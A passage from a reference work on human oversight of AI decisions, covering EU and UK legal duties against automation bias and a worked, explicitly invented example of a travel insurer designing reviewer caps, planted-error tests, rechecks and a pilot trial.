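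The argument closest to Brandwine's is that better-behaved AI will make human vigilance unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also say careless approval could make AI systems worse, because developers train models partly on people's reactions. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in a deployed agent. Even so, the risk gives developers a reason to leave hurried approvals out of their training data.

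The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues would also let agents do routine things without asking, to save people's attention for decisions that need it. They object to removing the prompts without supporting the people who remain, and their paper lists many ways to support them. If an organisation automates 95% of approvals, whoever handles the other 5% gets harder cases and less practice, as in Gan and Gan's model of a good checker and a weak fallback.

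In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose a middle position. Agents would carry out low-risk actions alone, a person would confirm medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence for them, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. Reviewers would also justify important decisions in their own words. The proposal has no data behind it and depends heavily on who assigns the risk levels. A fixed list of commands would misclassify many actions, because deleting a file is trivial in a scratch folder but ruinous in a customer's records.

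### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

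These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says this seems to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history does not explain why the article names only this one.

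Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the duty just by printing a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing is not. The experiments support their reading. The students in the flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The Act also mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, how long they have, and what happens to people who disagree with the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 can plausibly be read together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes of automation bias they control, though no court has yet confirmed this. On their reading, a hospital that trained its reviewers well but gave them 400 cases a day could not blame the software company for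 what they missed.

A provider worried about fines could also design its system to make reviewers doubt everything. The false alarms would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. For example, a suspicious reviewer might turn down a sound loan application. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice more readily than wrongly following it.

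### Proving that a reviewer relied too much on the machine

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a court would first need evidence that automation bias had occurred, and a single bad decision is weak evidence because attentive reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewers' training and check the logs for decisions made too quickly.

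People may disagree about which decision is correct. One example is hiring software whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. A reviewer might still think the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such ratios. Nobody can show that the reviewer was wrong to accept the system's decision without knowing what the correct decision was.

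Planted errors avoid both difficulties, since they provide many observations and the organisation knows the right answers in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier write that the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they do not name planted errors as a way to do this. They doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They suggest a cheaper alternative, in which the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research so that providers have to keep up with it.

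When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not set a number of reviewers, a time per case or a share of cases to be rechecked.

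A provider can exempt a system on the high-risk list from these duties by declaring that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper review. The provider makes this judgment itself, before the system goes on sale and before anyone has seen how reviewers behave. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool intended only as support can end up making the decision if its users defer to it.

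An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may cover some of these cases. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender bases its own decision mainly on that score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

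### Advice from the EU's data protection supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more practical advice. Its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes several of the techniques in this reference. It suggests that auditors examine whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the system's output. It recommends that a second person check critical decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently, and that reviewers see examples of the system's failures during training. It also presents the threat images projected into scans of airport luggage as a way to keep people engaged. The paper is not a legal interpretation or an official policy position, so an organisation cannot be fined for ignoring it.

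Audits need to measure more than how often reviewers agree with a system. Spanish police officers, for example, accepted the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect deference to the program or good recommendations.

In a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, EU researchers gave some participants recommendations from a system designed to be fair and others recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Hiding the recommendations would have done little to change that, because the reviewers' own priorities were part of the problem.

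TechDispatch is more cautious about checking only a sample of decisions. By the time a reviewer finds an error in the sample, the decision may have harmed someone, and people whose cases were not selected get no protection. It therefore advises checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people. It also warns organisations against making the reviewer a scapegoat. When a reviewer misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many.

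### Meaningful review in Britain

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records. An organisation whose reviewers approve everything unread may therefore be making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

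The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI that human involvement is meaningful only if reviewers have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation and weigh it against the other information available. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. A low override rate is not enough to show that decisions are solely automated, but an organisation with a low rate needs other evidence that its reviewers were paying attention.

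The regulator's audit material for AI suggests getting that evidence through "mystery shopping" exercises, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading data to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI's decision. This plants an error in the AI's input instead of its output. The regulator does not require these exercises, and neither British nor EU law sets a detection rate that reviewers have to reach.

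## Planning a review programme, with a worked example

The law sets no detection rate, so an organisation has to decide how much review it needs. This invented example shows how a travel insurer might do that. The insurer's AI system decides 2,000 claims a day, paying in full, paying in part or refusing, and gets 2% of them wrong. A person must approve every decision before the customer hears about it.

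### Defining the errors and measuring the present team

The insurer counts a decision as wrong if it refuses a valid claim, pays an invalid one, or gets the amount wrong by more than €50. Of the 40 wrong decisions on an average day, ten refuse a valid claim. Each of those takes up about 25 hours if nobody catches it, including the customer's time and that of the staff who handle the complaint. The other 30 take up about five hours each, so the average for an uncaught error is ten hours.

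Twelve people now review the claims and settle any objections, spending two minutes on each claim. To measure how many errors they catch, the insurer plants 20 known errors a day for two weeks. The reviewers catch 59 of the 200, or about 30%, plus or minus six percentage points. They also raise 12 valid objections to real decisions each day, which is consistent with catching 30% of 40 errors a day. The insurer also rechecks 500 approved claims in full, which should turn up about seven errors. If it finds many more, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than natural ones.

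The rest of the plan depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Average time to come across an error, κ | 4 minutes |
| Chance of recognising it with the AI's answer in view | 75% |
| Chance of recognising it in judge-first review | 90% |
| Extra time to record a first answer | 2 minutes |
| Sound decisions that reviewers wrongly reject | 2% |
| Time to settle an objection and make any repair | 10 minutes |
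| Average cost of an escaped error, in every risk group | 600 minutes |

The calculation also assumes that whoever settles an objection gets it right. Lijo's detection curve has reviewers recognise every error they look at, so multiplying it by a recognition share r leaves room for anchoring. The detection rate after V minutes of checking is then

r · [1 − exp(−V/4)].

For a two-minute review with the AI's answer in view, that gives the 30% the insurer measured. The 90% for judge-first review is the least certain number in the table, because making people judge first helped with photographs of meals but not with heart sounds. Travel claims are more like the meal photographs, since an invoice or a policy clause can usually settle a disagreement.

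### Sorting claims and dividing the time

How much human review an AI system needs depends on how well the insurer can tell in advance which decisions are likely to be wrong, not just on the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 claims a day, that would be a difference of 192 reviews.

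The insurer sorts claims into groups by value, number of documents and the AI system's confidence. It makes sure each group contains both payments and refusals, so that reviewers cannot infer the AI's answer from a claim's group.

| Risk group | Claims | Errors | Checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, judge-first | 200 | 20 | 10 min | 83% | 3.5 |
| Medium | 600 | 15 | 4 min | 47% | 7.9 |
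| Low | 1,200 | 5 | 1 min | 17% | 4.2 |

Lijo's formula for the best checking time, adjusted for recognition, gives about ten minutes for the high-risk group, four for the medium-risk group and none for the low-risk group. The insurer spends a minute on each low-risk claim only because its rules require a person to approve it. These checks take 20 hours a day in total and catch less than one error. If the insurer could change the rule, it could use the same 20 hours to check 100 random low-risk claims properly. That would catch even fewer errors but give a much better estimate of how many there are.

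Only high-risk claims get judge-first review. Each reviewer handles nine or ten of them a day, which also provides regular practice at deciding claims unaided. For medium-risk claims, the insurer makes the AI's decision easier to check. The screen splits it into whether the policy covers the event, what the customer lost and what the policy deducts, with a link to the evidence for each. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people check it. If the links cut κ from four minutes to three, reviewers would catch one more error a day in this group in the same amount of time. The totals below do not include this gain.

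### Caps, rechecks, planted errors and rewards

Nobody may review for more than five hours a day. Reviewing takes about 102 hours a day, including the planted errors, so the insurer needs 21 reviewers. Each reviewer spends about another hour a day settling objections to other people's claims and rechecking colleagues' approvals, which gives them a change of task.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time each needs, and C the reviewers' available time. With 21 reviewers, C is 105 hours. If two of them are ill, it falls to 95, and seven hours of review will not get done. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how reviewers tend to leave more drafts unchecked as the queue grows, because each minute of checking holds up more work. The insurer therefore decides in advance that low-risk claims will wait until the next day, and that trained staff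 from another department will help if the backlog exceeds two days.

Every day, software picks 20 approved claims from each group, and a second person decides them without seeing the first decision. That is 10% of the high-risk group, 3.3% of the medium and 1.7% of the low. Over a month of 20 working days, this gives 400 rechecks in each group.

The insurer continues to plant 20 errors a day: eight in the high-risk group, eight in the medium and four in the low. Each is an old claim with the customer's details removed and one fact changed. The planted errors raise the share of what reviewers see that is wrong from 2% to about 3%. The evidence that such a small increase makes people more alert is weak, so the calculation treats planted errors only as a measurement tool.

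The insurer decides to give a day's pay to anyone who identifies a cause of repeated errors, and expects to pay two of these rewards a month. It decides against a bounty for each error because reviewers catch about 24 a day, so a bounty of an hour's pay would cost about 24 hours' pay a day. It also stops using claims per hour in appraisals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of people whose employer measures throughput.

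### Staff hours and escaped errors

| Work | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| High-risk claims, 12 minutes each | 40.0 |
| Medium-risk claims, 4 minutes each | 40.0 |
| Low-risk claims, 1 minute each | 20.0 |
| Settling about 64 objections | 10.6 |
| Rechecking 60 approvals, 12 minutes each | 12.0 |
| Writing 20 planted errors and reviewing them | 7.2 |
| Rewards, as hours of pay | 0.8 |
| Total | 130.6 |

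The next table compares the present team, which spends about 75 hours a day, with the plan and with three ways the result could differ. The last column adds ten hours for each escaped error.

| | Staff hours | Escaped errors | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present team | 75 | 28.2 | 357 |
| The plan's hours, spread evenly over all claims | 131 | 22.1 | 352 |
| The plan | 131 | 14.9 | 280 |
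| The plan, if judge-first review has no effect | 130 | 17.6 | 306 |
| The plan, if the risk groups are useless | 129 | 26.5 | 394 |

The plan roughly halves the number of escaped errors. Most of the benefit comes from spending more time on the claims most likely to be wrong, so the insurer would still be much better off than now even if judge-first review had no effect. Recording first answers takes 400 minutes a day in the high-risk group, which is worthwhile if judge-first review raises recognition from 75% to at least 79%.

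Bad sorting would do much more damage. If the groups were unrelated to where the errors were, 24 of the 40 errors would be in claims that get one minute each. The insurer would be paying for 54 more hours a day than now and catching hardly any more errors. To protect against this, the insurer rechecks some of the low-risk group. It should find about one error a month this way if the sorting is good, and between five and six if the sorting is useless. It reviews its sorting if it finds four or more in a month, which would happen only 3% of the time with good sorting.

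These totals depend on the cost of an escaped error, which people will disagree about. Lijo suggests reporting the break-even defect cost, the cost at which the decision changes. The plan takes 55 more hours a day and lets through 13 fewer errors, so it saves time overall if each escaped error takes up more than about 250 minutes. The assumed 600 minutes (ten hours) is well above that, but it includes customers' time. An insurer that bore only four of those ten hours would have to hire nine more reviewers and would roughly break even on its own time.

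### Measures that support each other and measures that conflict

Planted errors and rechecks work well together, as they did in the baseline measurement. Planted errors also reveal more in judge-first review, because the log records the reviewer's answers before and after seeing the AI's. A reviewer whose first answer misses the error may need more time or better knowledge of the policies. If the reviewer finds the error but then switches to the AI's answer, the insurer could instead help by sending disagreements straight to a colleague.

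A bounty is meant to make reviewers check for longer, which they cannot do if they must finish each claim in a few minutes. The easiest way to earn more is then to object more readily. If false alarms rose from 2% to 4%, colleagues would spend another six and a half hours a day settling 39 more objections. If the limit were on total hours instead, reviewers would neglect low-risk claims, because errors are so much more likely in high-risk ones that the first minute spent on one would earn almost 30 times as much in bounties. Anyone who wants to use bounties should loosen the time limits first and charge reviewers for invalid objections.

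Planted errors conflict with rejection quotas. Suppose each reviewer had to reject 3% of claims, or about three a day. A planted error would count toward the three, so a reviewer who had found one would need only two more rejections and could then stop looking. The insurer also couldn't tell whether a reviewer who caught many planted errors was good at spotting them or was rejecting claims to fill the quota.

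Judge-first review is hard to fit to a fixed deadline, because recording a first answer takes two minutes however short the review is. With 12 minutes in total, judge-first review catches 83% of errors and ordinary review catches 71%. With six minutes, the figures are 57% and 58%. In practice the advantage would probably disappear before reviews became that short, because a reviewer in a hurry may enter a token first answer. When there isn't enough time for judge-first review, the insurer should let the claims wait, or switch openly to ordinary review and record the change in the log for each claim affected.

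### What to monitor and when to act

Mitchell and colleagues have compiled an inventory of ways to support people who oversee AI agents. It covers steps that make people think, decisions about what needs approval, monitoring of reviewers' behaviour, training, workload and job design. It is a proposal based on earlier research, and nobody has tested it as a programme. The insurer takes most of its signals from the inventory but has to set its own thresholds, because it includes none.

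| Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time during a shift | Last hour a quarter below the first | A break, then shorter sessions |
| Review time against difficulty | High-risk median below 8 minutes for two weeks, or long files take no longer than short ones | Rotation to other work, and a look at the workload |
| Override rate | Fewer than 20 objections in two weeks | Recheck a sample of that reviewer's approvals |
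| Requests for more evidence | No more common for high-risk claims than for low-risk ones over a month | Coaching on which document settles which question |
| Missed planted errors | Four or more of about eight high-risk ones in a month | A conversation, then retraining if it happens again |
| Team's disagreement with the AI | 33 or more of the 200 high-risk claims in a day | Pause the AI for high-risk claims |

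If the median review takes eight minutes, six are left for checking, which would cut detection in the high-risk group from 83% to 70%. But a fall in review time can also mean that the tools have improved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so neither speed nor confidence is a good measure on its own.

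A reviewer should raise about 30 objections in two weeks, and a careful reviewer would fall below 20 by chance about 2% of the time. The trend matters too, because attention may slip so gradually that it takes months to cross a threshold. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of how code reviewers become habituated to AI, found that approval rates changed at a roughly constant rate over time, not suddenly. It did not find the decline in reviewers' language that earlier work might have predicted, so analysing their written comments may be a poor substitute for counting approvals. If the whole team's overrides decline, the insurer should look at the rechecks before blaming anyone, since the AI system may have improved.

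The idea of counting requests for evidence comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who think a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But the count can mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible symptoms. They felt very confident but often missed these mistakes, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them or misread the evidence they had. Similarly, a travel insurance reviewer could open every document and never compare the dates on the ticket with those on the policy. The insurer therefore records which documents people opened and whether they were the ones that mattered.

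A reviewer who still catches 83% of high-risk planted errors would miss at least four of eight in about one month in 28, compared with nearly two months in three for a reviewer who catches only half. One such month therefore justifies a conversation with the reviewer, but it isn't enough to conclude that their catch rate has fallen.

The last signal is how often reviewers disagree with the AI system, which should be on about 20 of the 200 high-risk claims each day. The number would reach 33 by chance about once a year, but on three days out of four if the system's error rate in this group doubled. The physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI system doubted themselves, so the programme should track this number whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

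If the AI system is paused, somebody has to do its work. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, suggests having a fallback and agreeing in advance how long it must last. If deciding a claim by hand takes 20 minutes, the high-risk group would need 67 hours a day instead of 40. The reviewers could manage that for a few days by postponing low-risk claims and handling fewer medium-risk ones. They could not decide every claim by hand, because that would take 667 hours a day.

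The insurer also keeps a log of errors discovered later. Chan and colleagues recommend recording how severe each defect was, what kind of human review the output had, whether AI helped with it, and how long the defect took to find. Serious errors that take months to find may never appear in a monthly report.

### Running a pilot

Before involving reviewers, the insurer can test the AI system with little effort. *The Checking Problem* (2026) suggests running the same input three times to see whether the answer changes, and checking that the passages the system cites exist. Many pilots report only accuracy, although the consistency of the answers and the reliability of the citations affect how long a person needs to check the work.

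Sorting and longer checking times can start for everyone, since rechecks will soon show whether the sorting works. Judge-first review needs a trial because the evidence for it is mixed. Using it on a random half of the high-risk claims could blur the comparison, because a reviewer who judges first on one claim may approach the next one differently.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) discusses this problem for trials of AI assistance. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a system. Their solution, a stepped double wedge design, randomises people instead of decisions, with some starting late and others stopping early.

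The insurer can apply the same design to judge-first review, with 20 reviewers over five months. Two reviewers use judge-first review throughout, and two never use it. Eight begin without it, and two of them switch to it in each of the second, third, fourth and fifth months. The other eight begin with it, and two of them stop using it in each of those months. Software assigns the schedules and the claims at random. Everyone gets 12 minutes for a high-risk claim, so reviewers who don't record a first answer have two more minutes for checking.

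This design separates several effects that a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up:

- The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses judge-first review.
- The habituation effect is the further change as they get used to it.
- The global effect is the sum of those two.
- The skilling effect is the difference that remains after they stop, compared with people who never started.

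Suppose judge-first review raises detection by 11 points at first but by only three in the fifth month. If the insurer measured the effect only in the fifth month, it could not tell whether the method had never worked well or its effect had worn off. If it had faded, the insurer could try refresher training or use judge-first review on fewer claims.

Over five months, reviewers would see 800 high-risk planted errors, half of them under each method. That is enough to estimate the average effect to within about six percentage points, and the assumptions above predict an effect of 11. The pilot would be weaker at detecting whether the benefit fades. The comparison between reviewers' first month of judge-first review and their later months has a margin of error of about eight points, so the insurer would notice only if most of the benefit disappeared. Both margins treat every planted error as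 independent, so the real ones would be somewhat wider. If the pilot succeeds, the insurer should keep measuring the effect by having each reviewer work without judge-first review for one randomly chosen month a year.

Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that one person's schedule does not affect how colleagues behave, which is doubtful in a team whose members talk to each other. Gan and Gan propose randomising clusters of teams when introducing a checking tool, to limit this influence, but an insurer with only one team cannot do that. The method also assumes that the AI system stays the same during the trial, so the insurer should delay updates or restart the trial after a large one.

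The pilot's measure of success should be errors caught, not how often reviewers change their minds. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people who changed their opinions more were not always more accurate or less reliant on the AI. Participants' thinking style sometimes mattered as much as the forcing step, so judge-first review may suit some reviewers better than others.

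### Who does what

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into three layers. People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, but they look at different things and act at different speeds. The insurer could fill in the framework like this:

| Layer | People | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reviewers | Single claims | Change or hold a decision |
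| Systemic | A quality analyst and an engineer | Rechecks, planted errors and disagreement with the AI | Change the risk groups or pause the AI |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints, unfair patterns and the use of staff data | Require a pause or a correction |

Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They did this only on paper, so their framework, like Mitchell and colleagues' inventory, is an untested proposal. The exercise did reveal a problem in the hiring case, where two people shared responsibility for oversight and each could have left it to the other. The insurer has the same weakness in its systemic layer, so it should name one person on each shift who must pause the AI when the threshold is crossed.

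*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to know when and how to act. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to keep their attention on the task, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it is useful for finding gaps in a plan. For example, the insurer's reviewers might have the documents, time and will to do the job, but they would have almost no causal power if colleagues overturned nearly all their objections without reading them.

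Pay and reporting lines can undermine fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both prevent unfair selection and invite only the candidates who look best. At the insurer, a claims manager with a bonus for quick settlements or low payouts has a similar conflict. Reviewers should therefore report to the quality department, and nobody who gains when a decision goes through should approve it or settle objections to it. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people may stop overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. But the ICO recommends logging the reasons for overrides, so the insurer asks for a one-line reason for each override and for a random share of approvals.

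Two claims specialists who neither review claims nor manage reviewers write the planted errors. One changes a fact and the other confirms that the result is wrong, without knowing which reviewer will get it. Only these two and the engineer who maintains the release block can see the hidden tags.

### Monitoring staff fairly

All of this requires the insurer to record how long reviewers take, which documents they open and what they miss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers can reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that reviewers will adapt to whatever the employer measures, but they leave open how best to handle these problems.

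Before the programme starts, the insurer should tell staff roughly how common planted errors are, what the software records, who sees those records and what happens when someone crosses a threshold. Staff need the same notice before the two-week baseline measurement, even though they may be more careful than usual during those weeks.

Asking each reviewer to sign a consent form is not enough, because European data protection authorities have long doubted that employees can consent freely when they may fear the consequences of refusing. Consulting worker representatives is more meaningful, and some countries require it. In Germany, for instance, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. An AI system that scored the reviewers could also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which lists systems for monitoring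 and evaluating workers.

The insurer and the representatives could agree that each reviewer's results are seen only by that reviewer and one coach, while managers see only team figures. The insurer would delete individual records after six months and would not use them for pay, ranking or dismissal. Apart from the ethical objection, a ranking would mostly reflect luck, because eight planted errors a month measure a person's detection rate only to within about 26 points. The agreement could make an exception for deliberate deception, such as entering invented first answers for weeks. Even then, somebody outside the reviewer's line of management should investigate, and the reviewer should be able to respond and bring a representative.

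If representatives refused individual monitoring altogether, the insurer could still plant 20 errors a day and estimate the team's detection rate to within five percentage points each month. It could also keep the rechecks, the caps and the rule for pausing the AI. But it could no longer notice when one reviewer had stopped checking, and would have to rely more on rechecks and on colleagues asking for help.
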